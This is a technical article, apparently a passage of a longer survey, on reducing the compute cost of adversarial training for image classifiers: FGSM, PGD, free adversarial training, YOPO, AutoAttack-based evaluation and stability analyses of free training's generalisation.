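# Cheap adversarial training: free, fast and single-step methods

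## What robust training is and why it cost so much before 2019

Adversarial training trains an image classifier to keep its answer when someone tampers with the picture. Ordinary training shows a neural network labelled images and adjusts its weights to lower a loss, a number that is large when the network gives the right label little probability. The resulting network can classify untouched photographs very well but fail on almost all of them after changes that a person would hardly notice. *Adversarial Training for Free!* (Shafahi, Xu and colleagues, 2019) reports one such network that reached 95.01% accuracy on CIFAR-10, a standard collection of small colour photographs in ten classes, but 0.00% under a 20-step attack. Researchers call the altered images adversarial examples. Adversarial training puts them into the training set by searching for a harmful change to each image at every step,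 before updating the weights. This search produces the robustness but takes most of the computing time.

The search needs a limit, because an attacker who can change the image without restriction can fool anyone. The usual limit is a perturbation budget, ε, which caps the change to any single pixel value. If δ is the perturbation (the list of all changes), the condition is ‖δ‖∞ ≤ ε, where the ℓ∞ norm of a list is the largest absolute value in it. A budget of 8/255 lets the attacker change every colour value in the image at once, each by up to 8 steps up or down on the 255-step brightness scale.

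### The objective and the two standard attacks

Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (2014), in *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples*, argued that small changes do so much damage because there are so many pixels. Take a linear score w·x with n inputs and weights of average size m. Moving every input by ε in the direction of its weight's sign raises the score by εmn. The budget stays the same as n grows, but the effect keeps growing, and even a CIFAR-10 image has 3,072 inputs. They supposed that deep networks behave linearly enough for the same trick to work on the loss. Approximate the loss around the image by a straight line, and the worst perturbation inside the budget has a closed form:

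$$x_{\text{adv}} = x + \varepsilon \,\operatorname{sign}\big(\nabla_x L(\theta, x, y)\big)$$

Here θ stands for the weights, y for the true label, and L for the loss, and the gradient is taken with respect to the pixels. This is the fast gradient sign method (FGSM), which takes one step of fixed size. The step finds the true worst case for logistic regression, but for a deep network it only approximates it, and how well depends on how close to linear the loss is within the budget. Goodfellow and colleagues also trained on the perturbed images. On handwritten digits, training on an even mixture of clean and perturbed images reduced a network's error rate on FGSM examples from 89.4% to 17.9%.

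Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, gave the procedure the form that nearly all later work starts from:

$$\min_\theta \; \mathbb{E}_{(x,y)}\Big[\max_{\|\delta\|_\infty \le \varepsilon} L(\theta, x+\delta, y)\Big]$$

The inner maximum is the attacker's problem: for this image and these weights, find the allowed perturbation with the highest loss. The outer minimum is the trainer's problem, to choose weights for which even that highest loss is low on average. FGSM is then one crude answer to the inner problem. Mądry and colleagues replaced it with projected gradient descent, PGD, which repeats the FGSM step at a smaller size α:

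$$x^{t+1} = \Pi\big(x^t + \alpha \,\operatorname{sign}(\nabla_x L(\theta, x^t, y))\big)$$

The projection Π moves any pixel that has left the budget back to the budget's edge, which for the ℓ∞ norm is just clipping. PGD-K means K such steps. For CIFAR-10, Mądry and colleagues used K = 7, a step size of 2/255, a budget of 8/255 and a random starting point.

The loss is not concave in the perturbation, so PGD could stop at a poor local maximum and miss far worse perturbations. Mądry and colleagues tested this by running PGD from 100,000 random starting points around each of several images. The runs ended in many different places, but their final losses were close together, with no outliers. The researchers acknowledged that an isolated, much worse perturbation could still exist within the budget, but the results suggest that other gradient-based attacks would not easily find one.

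The weight update also needs a justification, because the best perturbation changes whenever the weights change. Danskin's theorem, a classical result in optimisation, shows that if the loss is smooth and the perturbation maximises it exactly, differentiating with respect to the weights while holding the perturbation fixed gives a direction that reduces the worst-case loss. Real networks meet neither condition, since their loss has kinks and PGD only approximates the maximum, but the worst-case loss still fell steadily in the experiments.

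### Counting the cost

A convenient unit of training compute is the gradient pass, one full forward and backward run of the network on a minibatch (the small group of images used for each weight update). Ordinary training takes one gradient pass per minibatch. PGD-K training takes K passes in its inner loop, which searches for the perturbation, and one more to update the weights, for a total of K + 1. These passes must run in sequence because each step begins where the previous one ended, so more hardware can divide up a minibatch but cannot run the steps in parallel.

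An epoch-equivalent is the number of gradient passes in one epoch, or one sweep through the data, of ordinary training. Training for 100 epochs with PGD-7 requires 100 × (7 + 1) = 800 epoch-equivalents. Building perturbations takes 700 of these, and the weights receive exactly as many updates as in 100 ordinary epochs. In the comparison by Shafahi and colleagues, ordinary CIFAR-10 training took 780 minutes and PGD-7 training took 5,418, or nearly four days. That is about seven times as long, close to the eightfold increase in gradient passes.

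FGSM training came first and needs only two passes per minibatch, or 200 epoch-equivalents for the same 100 epochs. Researchers gave it up because the resulting networks resisted single-step attacks but not multi-step ones. Kurakin, Goodfellow and Bengio (2016), in *Adversarial Machine Learning at Scale*, trained with a close relative of FGSM on ImageNet, about 1.28 million photographs in 1,000 classes, and got 73.9% accuracy against the one-step attack but 1.5% against its iterated version. Tramèr, Kurakin and colleagues (2017), in *Ensemble Adversarial Training*, explained that one-step training has a degenerate solution. The loss can curve so sharply around each image that a single gradient points to a weak perturbation, so the training loss falls without real robustness. Mądry and colleagues likewise found that FGSM-trained networks had no robustness to PGD at larger perturbation budgets,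 though FGSM could still be a reasonable substitute for PGD at small ones, where the loss is nearly linear. FGSM training was considered inadequate until Wong, Rice and Kolter (2020), in *Fast Is Better than Free*, got useful robustness from it by starting FGSM from a random point. They also named its characteristic failure catastrophic overfitting.

### ImageNet before 2019

After one-step training was discredited, anyone who wanted a robust ImageNet classifier had to use multi-step training, which took more computation. Kurakin and colleagues, using 50 machines, had already tried training on iterative examples and reported that it took a lot of computation and brought no benefit.

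*Adversarial Logit Pairing* (Kannan, Kurakin and Goodfellow, 2018) trained one Inception v3 network, a convolutional classifier, on 53 workers, each with a P100 graphics card. Fifty workers contributed gradients and three were backups. Training took about six days, or about 318 days of work for a single card. The paper's version of PGD training, on a mixture of clean and perturbed images, reached only 3.9% accuracy under attack. Adding a penalty for differences between the network's outputs for an image and for its perturbed copy raised accuracy under attack to 27.9%.

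In *Feature Denoising for Improving Adversarial Robustness*, Xie, Wu and colleagues (2018) used 128 of the newer V100 cards and an inner loop of 30 steps. They estimated that this took about 30 times the computation of ordinary training. Counting the weight update makes it 31 times, so their 110 epochs took as much computation as 3,410 ordinary epochs. Training took 38 hours for a ResNet-101 (a convolutional network of 101 layers) and 52 hours for a ResNet-152, which would have taken about nine months on one card.

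Xie and colleagues' ResNet-101 reached 49.7% accuracy against a 10-step attack with plain PGD training, without the denoising layers they had set out to test. Kannan and colleagues' result of 3.9% was therefore not evidence that PGD training fails at this scale, although the two systems differ in too many ways to say which difference mattered. Adversarial training also reduced accuracy on clean images, where the ResNet-152 scored 62.32%, compared with 78.91% after ordinary training. Hardly anyone could repeat such experiments, let alone run the dozens of variations that research usually needs. Shafahi and colleagues described clusters of this size as far beyond the reach of most organisations, and the cheaper methods were meant to solve this problem.

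### How to measure robustness

A training method that uses less compute is useful only if the resulting network is still robust, and robustness is difficult to measure. Robust accuracy is the share of test images that a network still classifies correctly under a stated attack and budget. If the attack fails on an image, either no harmful perturbation exists or the attack missed it. Robust accuracy is therefore an upper bound on the true robustness to that kind of perturbation, and a weak attack gives a loose bound.

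A weak attack can overstate a network's robustness. The CIFAR-10 network of Mądry and colleagues scored 56.1% against FGSM, 50.0% against PGD-7 and 45.8% against PGD-20, with the same weights and perturbation budget. Testers can also strengthen PGD with restarts, running it from several random points and counting an image as robust only if every run fails. Mądry and colleagues' network for handwritten digits fell from 93.2% against 40 steps and one start to 89.3% against 100 steps and 20 starts. The ResNet-152 of Xie and colleagues fell from 52.5% against 10 steps to 39.2% against 2,000. Wong and colleagues used 50 steps with 10 restarts for their own CIFAR-10 tests, which takes up to 500 gradient passes per image.

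A longer attack sometimes removes nearly all of a network's apparent robustness. In *Evaluating and Understanding the Robustness of Adversarial Logit Pairing*, Engstrom, Ilyas and Athalye (2018) tested the network that Kannan and colleagues had released. Raising the number of PGD steps from the default 20 to 100 cut its accuracy considerably. Their own PGD attack, with up to 1,000 steps, reduced accuracy to 0.6%, compared with the published 27.9% under attacks of at most 10 steps. Kannan and colleagues accepted the result but replied that their published figures came from other, unreleased models, so the test did not cover the network behind the claim. Still, the penalty had evidently made the loss bumpier around the images, so gradient attacks needed more steps to succeed.

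More steps do not cure every weakness of PGD. Croce and Hein (2020), in *Reliable Evaluation of Adversarial Robustness with an Ensemble of Diverse Parameter-free Attacks*, pointed to two causes of inflated figures. One is the fixed step size: the loss stops rising after a few iterations, so a large step count can make an attack look stronger than it is. The other is the usual cross-entropy loss. Write z for the network's raw class scores and p for the probabilities it computes from them. The gradient that PGD follows is

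$$\nabla_x \text{CE} = (p_y - 1)\,\nabla_x z_y + \sum_{i \ne y} p_i \,\nabla_x z_i$$

and when the network is almost certain of the right class, p_y is close to 1, all the other p_i are close to 0, and every term vanishes. Computer arithmetic then rounds the gradient to exactly zero and PGD has nothing to follow. Multiplying all the scores by a large constant produces this state without changing a single decision of the classifier. So a network can look robust merely because its scores are large.

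Their remedy, AutoAttack, runs four attacks with fixed settings, and an image counts as robust only if it withstands all four.

- The first is a version of PGD on the cross-entropy loss that starts with a step of 2ε, halves it when progress stalls, and resumes from the best point so far.
- The second uses the same search with a different loss, the gap between the class scores divided by another gap between scores, so that rescaling the network has no effect. It aims at nine wrong classes in turn.
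- FAB looks for the smallest perturbation that changes the decision, again for nine target classes.
- Square Attack uses no gradients at all. It tries random changes, up to 5,000 per image, and keeps those that help.

The mixture matters because networks that resist one attack often fail against another. One CIFAR-10 defence classified 79.67% of images correctly under the first attack but 40.22% under the full set. Croce and Hein tested 49 deterministic models from published defences and measured lower accuracy under attack than originally reported for all but one. For 13 models, the drop exceeded 10 percentage points.

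PGD-based adversarial training came through with modest losses, and so did two of its cheap descendants. Croce and Hein give these CIFAR-10 figures at a budget of 8/255:

| Training method | Clean accuracy | Robust accuracy as reported | Under AutoAttack |
|---|---|---|---|
| PGD-7 (Mądry and colleagues) | 87.14% | 47.04% | 44.04% |
| Free adversarial training (Shafahi and colleagues) | 86.11% | 46.19% | 41.47% |
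| FGSM from a random start (Wong and colleagues) | 83.34% | 46.06% | 43.21% |

Judging by the reported figures, PGD-7 training, free training and FGSM training from a random start appear about equally robust, with free training slightly ahead of FGSM. Under a common attack, FGSM moves ahead of free training, and the gap between PGD-7 and free training grows from 0.85 points to 2.57. Methods in this field often differ by only a point or two, while a change of attack can easily move a figure by three to five. No standard correction works for the older numbers, because the size of the correction differs from model to model. Wong and colleagues acknowledged this problem when they compared their results with the older figures for free and PGD-7 training, noting that those figures came from strictly weaker attacks than their own.

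Robust accuracies are comparable only if the attacks also had the same budget and goal. Kannan and colleagues and Xie and colleagues both used targeted attacks on ImageNet, which must make the network choose one particular wrong class. An untargeted attack succeeds with any wrong class, which is easier. Xie and colleagues' 39.2% was measured against targeted attacks with a budget of 16 brightness levels. Another adversarially trained ImageNet network kept 27.6% accuracy under AutoAttack, which was untargeted and had a budget of only 4 levels. We can't tell from these two figures which network is more robust.

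## Free adversarial training and the reuse of one backward pass (2019)

PGD-7 training runs the network forward and backward eight times for every minibatch. Each backward pass works back from the loss, layer by layer. It can compute the gradient with respect to the weights along the way and, if it continues to the pixels, the gradient with respect to the image. PGD training uses only the image gradient from the first seven passes and only the weight gradient from the eighth. Free adversarial training, which Shafahi and colleagues released in April 2019, uses both gradients from every pass, so the search for a perturbation also trains the network.

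### The algorithm

The method has one new setting, m, the number of times training repeats each minibatch, and the name Free-m records it. The perturbation δ starts at zero. Training then draws a minibatch and goes through these steps m times:

1. Add δ to the images and run one forward and one backward pass. This gives the weight gradient, averaged over the minibatch, and a separate pixel gradient for each image.
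2. Update the weights: θ ← θ − τ·∇θL(θ, x + δ, y), where τ is the learning rate.
3. Update the perturbation with the pixel gradient from the same pass: δ ← clip(δ + ε·sign(∇ₓL(θ, x + δ, y)), −ε, ε). Here θ still means the weights before step 2.

After m repetitions, training moves to the next minibatch but keeps δ, so the new images start with the perturbations of the old ones. The number of epochs is the usual number divided by m.

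Dividing the number of epochs by m keeps the total computation the same. On a 200-epoch schedule with m = 8, Free-8 goes through the data 25 times and makes eight gradient passes on each minibatch, which equals 200 epochs of ordinary training. PGD-7 training on the same schedule takes the equivalent of 1,600 epochs and makes the same number of weight updates as Free-8. "Free" therefore means requiring no more computation than ordinary training of the same length, but that schedule was long. Wong and colleagues pointed out that the CIFAR-10 runs covered over 200 epochs and took more than ten hours, when ordinary training can finish in minutes.

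Each perturbation update takes a step of the full budget ε, as in FGSM. Since δ starts at zero, each of its entries can only be −ε, 0 or ε, and a pixel needs two steps to cross from one edge of the budget to the other. PGD-7 with steps of 2/255 inside a budget of 8/255 searches much more finely. YOPO, a generalisation of Free-m, confines most of the perturbation updates to the network's first layer. *FreeLB* (2019), a paper on language models, describes YOPO and Free-m as similar formulations.

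### Why training repeats each minibatch

The shared backward pass came from *Universal Adversarial Training* (Shafahi, Najibi and colleagues, 2018), which defended networks against universal perturbations. These are single patterns that an attacker can add to almost any image to change its label. Because all the images share the pattern, each minibatch can improve on the version left by the previous one, so one step per minibatch is enough and no minibatch needs to be repeated.

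A perturbation made for one image can't build up in this way, because the image returns only in the next epoch, and by then δ has been updated on hundreds of other minibatches. With one pass per visit, no image would ever receive a perturbation computed for it. Repeating each minibatch solves this, because the second pass uses one step of search on the right image, the third uses two, and so on. The first pass still uses a perturbation computed on other images. For m = 2, first passes account for half of all weight updates, which probably helps explain why Free-2 gives so little robustness.

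Repeating minibatches means that the network sees the whole dataset less often. Shafahi and colleagues worried that if all the informative images of a class fell in the first few minibatches, the network would not see them again for most of a long epoch and might forget them. To measure this effect separately from that of adversarial training, they repeated minibatches in ordinary training, without perturbations. Small values of m lowered clean accuracy slightly and large values lowered it a lot, especially on CIFAR-100, which has 100 classes instead of ten. But even at m = 16, the networks were more accurate on clean images than PGD-7-trained networks, which scored 87.25% on CIFAR-10 and 59.87% on CIFAR-100. At the values of m that Free-m needs, most of the lost clean accuracy therefore seems to come from the perturbations rather than the repetition.

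### Results on CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100

The CIFAR experiments used WRN-32-10, a wide residual network with 32 layers, each about ten times the standard width. The perturbation budget was 8/255, and robust accuracy here means accuracy under PGD-100.

| Training | CIFAR-10 clean | CIFAR-10 robust | Minutes | CIFAR-100 clean | CIFAR-100 robust | Minutes |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 95.01% | 0.00% | 780 | 78.84% | 0.00% | 811 |
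| Free-2 | 91.45% | 33.20% | 816 | 69.20% | 14.86% | 816 |
| Free-4 | 87.83% | 40.35% | 800 | 65.28% | 20.15% | 767 |
| Free-8 | 85.96% | 46.19% | 785 | 62.13% | 25.58% | 780 |
| Free-10 | 83.94% | 45.79% | 785 | 59.27% | 24.88% | 776 |
| PGD-2 | – | – | – | 67.94% | 16.50% | 2,053 |
| PGD-7 | 87.25% | 45.29% | 5,418 | 59.87% | 22.52% | 5,157 |

On CIFAR-10, Free-8 took five minutes longer than ordinary training and about a seventh as long as PGD-7. Its robust accuracy was 0.9 points higher than PGD-7's, and its clean accuracy was 1.3 points lower. On CIFAR-100, Free-8 beat PGD-7 by 3.1 points under attack and 2.3 points on clean images. As m increased, robust accuracy rose until m = 8 and then fell slightly, while clean accuracy fell throughout.

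Shafahi and colleagues checked in several ways that the robustness was real. Five separate runs of Free-8 averaged 46.49% accuracy against PGD-20 with 20 restarts, with a spread of 0.19 points. Accuracy was 46.60% against an attack using a different loss, which compares class scores directly. They also plotted the loss around test images and found that it changed most in the direction the attack had chosen, as expected if gradients point to real weaknesses.

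Free training's lead of 0.9 points on CIFAR-10 is still too small to be strong evidence. The PGD-7 figure comes from a public model trained by Mądry and colleagues, not by Shafahi and colleagues. When they moved Free-10 to a slightly deeper network and minibatches of 256 images, its accuracy under PGD-20 rose from 46.31% to 48.03%, so details of the set-up can change accuracy by more than the gap between the two methods. Under AutoAttack, PGD-7 is ahead, as the table in the previous section shows. The CIFAR-100 result is stronger evidence because Shafahi and colleagues trained both kinds of network themselves.

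### ImageNet and the claim of parity

The saving mattered most on ImageNet. Shafahi and colleagues trained each ResNet-50 in about 50 hours on a single workstation with four P100 GPUs. That is roughly eight GPU-days, compared with about 318 for Kannan and colleagues, who used a different network and a different attack. Ordinary training gave 76.0% accuracy on clean images and almost zero under untargeted PGD-100 with a perturbation budget of 2/255. Free-4 gave 64.4% on clean images and 43.4% under the same attack.

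Robust accuracy here rose from 36.3% for Free-2 to a peak at Free-4, then fell with more repetition to 41.9% for Free-6 and 40.0% for Free-8, while clean accuracy dropped to 58.1%. Free-4 was also the best setting at every perturbation budget tested, from 2/255 to 7/255. The best m on CIFAR was 8, so m, the method's one new setting, needs to be retuned for a new dataset.

Only one ImageNet experiment set Free-m against PGD training with everything else equal. At a budget of 4/255, Shafahi and colleagues trained one ResNet-50 with Free-4 and another with PGD-2, and then trained two larger networks with Free-4:

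| Network and training | Clean | Under PGD-100 | Training time (Free-4 on ResNet-50 = 1) |
|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50, Free-4 | 60.2% | 31.8% | 1 |
| ResNet-50, PGD-2 | 64.1% | 36.3% | 3.46 |
| ResNet-101, Free-4 | 63.3% | 34.3% | about 1.7 |
| ResNet-152, Free-4 | 64.4% | 36.0% | about 2.4 |

The PGD-2 network withstood the attack on about a seventh more images than Free-4 (4.5 points more, on a base of 31.8%), though Shafahi and colleagues called its results only slightly better. It was also 3.9 points better on clean images, so Free-4 had not simply traded robustness for clean accuracy. PGD-2 is also about the weakest multi-step method to compare against, whereas Xie and colleagues had used 30 steps on ImageNet.

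"Adversarial Training for Free!" reports that a ResNet-152 trained with Free-4 is nearly as robust as a ResNet-50 trained with PGD-2. But using the larger network loses most of the time saved, since it took about five days to train and the PGD-2 ResNet-50 took just over seven. The ResNet-152 also needs more computation to classify each image. The comparison doesn't isolate the effect of the training method either, because PGD-2 would presumably gain from a larger network too.

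Free training matched PGD training on CIFAR under PGD attacks but fell short on ImageNet, even though Free-4 had beaten PGD-2 by 3.7 points on CIFAR-100. Step size may be part of the reason. On ImageNet, the two PGD steps were 2/255 each and together spanned the budget of 4/255. The CIFAR-100 runs used the code of Mądry and colleagues, and if they kept its step of 2/255, two steps covered only half of the 8/255 budget. Overfitting, which the later work on generalisation highlights, may be another reason.

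### Perturbations for weights that have changed

Free-m departs from the min-max objective in a way that follows directly from sharing the backward pass. Number the repetitions on one minibatch by i. Then

$$\theta_{i+1} = \theta_i - \tau\,\nabla_\theta L(\theta_i,\, x+\delta_i,\, y), \qquad \delta_{i+1} = \text{clip}\big(\delta_i + \varepsilon\,\text{sign}\,\nabla_x L(\theta_i,\, x+\delta_i,\, y),\, -\varepsilon,\, \varepsilon\big)$$

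The next pass evaluates the loss at θᵢ₊₁ and δᵢ₊₁, but δᵢ₊₁ came from a gradient at θᵢ. The latest step in the perturbation is therefore one weight update out of date, the step before it is two updates out of date, and so on back through the repetitions. PGD training keeps the weights fixed while it searches for a perturbation, then updates them using the gradient at that perturbation. The argument from Danskin's theorem depends on the perturbation having been found for the current weights, which is not the case in Free-m.

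How much this matters depends on the learning rate τ. If τ is tiny, the weights hardly move during the m repetitions, and the perturbation updates approximate an m-step PGD search with large steps. At the high learning rates early in training, the weights may change enough between repetitions that the perturbation is aimed at a noticeably different network.

A second difference is that PGD training updates the weights only on finished perturbations, while Free-m also updates them on all the intermediate ones, which *Exploring Adversarial Examples and Adversarial Robustness of Convolutional Neural Networks* (2022) calls "immature". *Using Single-Step Adversarial Training to Defend Iterative Adversarial Examples* (2020) objected that the images in each minibatch are still single-step examples, and that replaying them as a remedy risks forgetting. The first objection is slightly inaccurate for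 the later repetitions, whose perturbations accumulate several steps, but it is right about the early ones.

None of this shows that the mismatch caused the ImageNet gap, because Free-4 and PGD-2 also differ in step size and in the number of sweeps through the data, and the experiment did not vary these differences separately.

### Does free training generalise better?

The generalisation gap is the difference between a network's robust accuracy (its accuracy under attack) on training images and on new ones. In multi-step adversarial training, this gap is very large. Late in training, robust accuracy falls on test images while it keeps rising on training images, a problem known as robust overfitting. In *Stability and Generalization in Free Adversarial Training*, Cheng, Fu and Farnia (2024) argued that Free-m is less prone to robust overfitting because it updates weights and perturbations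 together.

They trained ResNet-18 networks on CIFAR-10 at 8/255. The PGD and FGSM networks had 200 epochs, and Free-m had 200/m, so that the number of weight updates was the same. Robust accuracy was measured with PGD:

| Training | Robust, training images | Robust, test images | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| PGD-10 | 95.1% | 43.7% | 51.4 |
| FGSM from a random start | 81.4% | 38.9% | 42.5 |
| Free-2 | 37.9% | 28.2% | 9.7 |
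| Free-4 | 63.7% | 46.3% | 17.4 |
| Free-8 | 55.6% | 48.2% | 7.4 |
| Free-10 | 52.7% | 46.9% | 5.8 |

A small gap alone doesn't show that a network is robust, since a network that has learned nothing has no gap. Free-2, for example, has a smaller gap than Free-4 but is far less robust. However, Free-4, Free-8 and Free-10 also beat PGD-10 on test images, though they fit the training images much less well. They also did better against Square Attack and against adversarial examples made on other networks, neither of which relies on the gradients of the network being attacked.

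But these figures are from the end of training, when PGD-10 has overfitted most. Cheng and colleagues also report results for stopping at the 50th epoch, a quarter of the way through. PGD training then reached 47.1% on test images, better than both its own final result and Free-4's, while free training had reached only 35.4%. So stopping early recovers most of what Free-m seemed to gain. It still takes more computation, since 50 epochs of PGD-10 take 550 epoch-equivalents and the whole Free-4 run takes 200.

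This may also explain why free training matched or beat PGD training in some comparisons but not in others. If the PGD-7 networks in the 2019 comparison had overfitted by the end of their long runs, Free-8 was compared with weaker networks than PGD-7 can produce. Free-8's margin was larger on CIFAR-100 than on CIFAR-10, and Cheng and colleagues also found a wider gap for PGD-10 on CIFAR-100, at 75.7 points against 51.4 on CIFAR-10. Free training fell behind on ImageNet, which has about 25 times as many training images as either dataset. These results fit the explanation, but nobody designed the experiments to test it.

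#### The stability argument

Cheng and colleagues base their theory on algorithmic stability, which measures how much the trained network changes when one training example is replaced. If the change is small, the network can't depend much on any one example, so its average loss on new images must be close to its loss on the training images.

We can bound the change by tracking the distance between the weights of two training runs whose datasets differ in one image. If training always finds the exact worst perturbation, even a slight difference in weights can put the two runs' perturbations for the same image on opposite sides of the allowed region, up to 2ε apart. Each weight update can then push the runs apart by a fixed amount, even on minibatches without the differing image. Free-m instead moves the perturbation by gradient steps. If the loss is smooth, two runs with nearly equal weights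 take nearly equal steps, so their perturbations differ only in proportion to the difference in weights, and the fixed push disappears.

For T weight updates on n training images, the resulting upper bounds on the gap grow as

$$\text{exact maximisation: } O\!\left(\left(\tfrac{T}{n}\right)^{\frac{\lambda_V}{\lambda_V+1}}\right), \qquad \text{Free-}m\text{: } O\!\left(\tfrac{1}{n}\,T^{\frac{\lambda_F}{\lambda_F+1}}\right)$$

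with

$$\lambda_V = \beta c, \qquad \lambda_F = \beta c\left(1 + \tfrac{\beta c}{m} + \alpha\varepsilon\psi\beta\right)^{m-1}$$

Here β measures how quickly the gradients can change, c sets the learning rate, α is the step size of the perturbation, and 1/ψ is the smallest allowed length of the pixel gradient. The proof covers perturbations of bounded Euclidean length. If T grows no faster than n, the bound for Free-m is smaller by a factor of order T^(−1/(λ_F + 1)).

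Cheng and colleagues acknowledge that they compare upper bounds and not the gaps themselves. A more serious problem is that the constants nearly eliminate the predicted advantage. They measured gradient lengths as small as about 0.001, which makes ψ about 1,000. With their budget of 128/255 and β near 1, αεψβ is in the hundreds, and for m = 4 the formula cubes it. This makes λ_F so large that the exponent −1/(λ_F + 1) is practically zero.

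The theorem's better bound also probably does not come from the simultaneous updates. Cheng and colleagues prove a bound of the same form for FGSM training, which holds the weights fixed while it computes the perturbation. Both methods take gradient steps rather than maximising exactly. Real PGD does too, so a similar argument would seem to apply to it, with worse constants. The measured gap for FGSM, 42.5 points, is also much closer to PGD's than to Free-4's, even though the theory groups FGSM with Free-m. Finally, the proof uses a version of Free-m that draws a new random perturbation for each minibatch, whereas the original carries the old one over.

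On Tiny-ImageNet, a reduced version of ImageNet, Free-4 had almost the same generalization gap as PGD-10. At 4/255, its robust accuracy was 99.8% on training images and 14.5% on test images, a gap of 85.3 points compared with PGD-10's 86.1. Only Free-8 and Free-10 reduced the gap much, to 44.5 and 22.7 points, and the best robust test accuracy was still just 16.8%. Another stability analysis, *Algorithmic Stability Based Generalization Bounds for Adversarial Training*, attributes robust overfitting to the sign function in PGD's steps. The original Free-m uses the same sign function, so under that explanation its smaller gap would need a different cause.

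### Free-m as a research tool

Researchers who need many robust networks, rather than the most robust one, have found Free-m convenient. *Explaining V1 Properties with a Biologically Constrained Deep Learning Architecture* (2023), a study of networks modelled on the visual cortex, used code released by Shafahi and colleagues to apply Free-4 at 2/255 to ImageNet networks that had already gone through ordinary training.

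Awad, Mohamed and Gomaa (2025), in *Defense That Attacks*, used free adversarial training on a larger scale. They trained 36 ImageNet architectures with Free-4 at 2/255, both convolutional networks and vision transformers, which process an image as a sequence of patches. They tested whether adversarial examples made on a robust network also fool other networks. With perturbations of up to 16/255, free-trained targets averaged 48.09% accuracy on examples made on ordinary networks and 13.16% on examples made on free-trained networks. For ordinary targets, the averages were 32.88% and 26.58%. An attacker who can't see inside the target would therefore do better to prepare the attack on a robust network.

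These networks were less robust than the method allows. The ResNet-50 of Awad and colleagues had 31.49% accuracy under PGD-20 at 2/255, whereas the one in the 2019 paper had 43.4% under PGD-100. Awad and colleagues used perturbation steps of 0.6 brightness levels instead of the full 2, and they decided when to stop training convolutional networks by the loss on clean images. Either choice could have reduced robustness. All their adversarially trained networks were also trained with Free-m. Cheng and colleagues had found that perturbations made on free-trained networks transfer better than those made on PGD-trained or FGSM-trained ones, so part of the effect may be specific to Free-m rather than common to adversarial training in general.

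## YOPO and perturbations carried across epochs (2019–2020)

Free-m uses each backward pass twice, but every step of its perturbation still takes a full gradient pass. In YOPO, most of these steps need much less computation because they run through the network's first layer alone. *You Only Propagate Once* (Zhang, Zhang and colleagues, 2019) introduced the method in May 2019, within days of Free-m. Two later methods, ATTA and SIM-Adv, take one ordinary step per epoch and store the result, so each image's perturbation builds up over several epochs.

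### Freezing the later layers

Split the network into its first layer f₀, with weights θ₀, and everything after it, g. By the chain rule, the pixel gradient is a product of two factors:

$$\nabla_\delta L = p \cdot \nabla_\delta f_0(x+\delta, \theta_0), \qquad p = \nabla_{f_0} L\big(g(f_0(x+\delta,\theta_0)),\, y\big)$$

The vector p is the gradient of the loss at the first layer's output. Computing it takes a forward pass through the whole network and a backward pass through all the later layers, which is nearly all the work. The second factor involves only the first layer. PGD recomputes both factors at every step. YOPO-m-n goes through m rounds, and in each round j it computes p once and uses it for n steps:

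1. Run a full forward and backward pass at the current perturbation δ^{j,0} to get p.
2. Holding p constant, take n steps through the first layer: δ^{j,s+1} = δ^{j,s} + α·p·∇f₀(x + δ^{j,s}, θ₀), for s = 0, …, n − 1.
3. Start the next round from the result: δ^{j+1,0} = δ^{j,n}.

After the last round, training updates the weights once, using the sum of the weight gradients at the m perturbations that ended the rounds:

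$$\theta \leftarrow \theta - \tau \sum_{j=1}^{m} \nabla_\theta L(\theta,\, x+\delta^{j,n},\, y)$$

Zhang and colleagues write the perturbation step without PGD's sign function and clipping, though their step size of 2/255 makes sense only with them.

"You Only Propagate Once" counts m full passes per minibatch, because the pass that gives p for one round also gives the weight gradient for the end of the previous round. The formula as written needs one more pass for the last weight gradient. YOPO-5-3 therefore takes 15 perturbation steps in five or six passes, while PGD-10 takes 10 steps in 10 passes and needs an eleventh for the weight gradient. An epoch of YOPO-5-3 should take about half as long as an epoch of PGD-10.

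Zhang and colleagues describe Free-m as essentially YOPO-m-1 with a different schedule for the weights. Free-m updates them after every pass, so its perturbations are always based on earlier weights, whereas YOPO keeps the weights fixed until the search is over. The researchers' other reason for keeping the weights fixed was momentum, which most training uses and which adds a running average of past gradients to each update. They warned of serious overfitting if that average builds up over several versions of the same minibatch.

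### What Pontryagin's principle contributes

Zhang and colleagues derived YOPO from optimal control, the theory of steering a system over time. They treat the layers as successive moments, the activations as the system's state, and each layer's weights as the controls at that moment. The trainer chooses the controls to lower the final loss, and an adversary shifts the starting state, which is the input, by δ to raise it.

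Pontryagin's maximum principle gives conditions that an optimal solution must meet, one layer at a time. Leaving out penalties on the weights, define for each layer t a quantity called the Hamiltonian,

$$H_t = p_{t+1} \cdot f_t(x_t, \theta_t)$$

where p_{t+1} is the loss gradient at that layer's output with its sign reversed. The best weights for a layer maximise that layer's Hamiltonian, summed over the images. The best perturbation minimises H₀ = p₁·f₀(x + δ, θ₀), and δ enters no other Hamiltonian. In plain words, the perturbation is directly coupled only to the first layer's weights, and everything later in the network affects it through p. If we knew the right p, we could find the perturbation without touching the later layers again.

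The chain rule is enough to write down the algorithm. The principle adds a reason for splitting the problem at the first layer, and would also allow methods other than gradient steps for minimising H₀. But its conditions describe the optimum, where p is already correct, and they don't determine how long an old p remains usable during training. The theorem also assumes that each layer is twice differentiable, which is false for layers that use ReLU, the common activation function that replaces negative values with zero. A reviewer for the machine-learning conference NeurIPS raised this point in the published reviews (2019).

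### When the frozen gradient becomes inaccurate

The true p changes as soon as the perturbation moves, because the later layers then receive different inputs. The more sharply those layers curve, and the further the n cheap steps travel, the worse the frozen value becomes. In *Robust Deep Learning as Optimal Control*, Seidman, Fazlyab and colleagues (2020) proved that the error in p is at most proportional to α(n − 1). They then bounded how much an imperfect search adds to the error in the weight updates. With the constants collected into A and B, the bound grows with

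$$\mathcal{E}(m,n) = A\left(1-\frac{\mu}{L}\right)^{mn+1} + B\,(n-1)^2$$

Here L limits how quickly the pixel gradient can change and μ measures how strongly the loss curves downwards around its peak. The first term shrinks as the total number of steps, mn, rises. The second comes from freezing p, and is zero at n = 1, when YOPO recomputes p at every step. For a fixed number of full passes, adding steps that reuse p therefore helps up to a point and can then do harm. Seidman and colleagues' experiments on a robust classification problem supported this.

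The proof excludes ReLU and assumes that the loss has a single peak inside the perturbation budget. Mądry and colleagues' PGD runs ended at many different points, which suggests that real networks don't satisfy the single-peak assumption. The bound is more useful for explaining the trade-off between m and n than for choosing their values.

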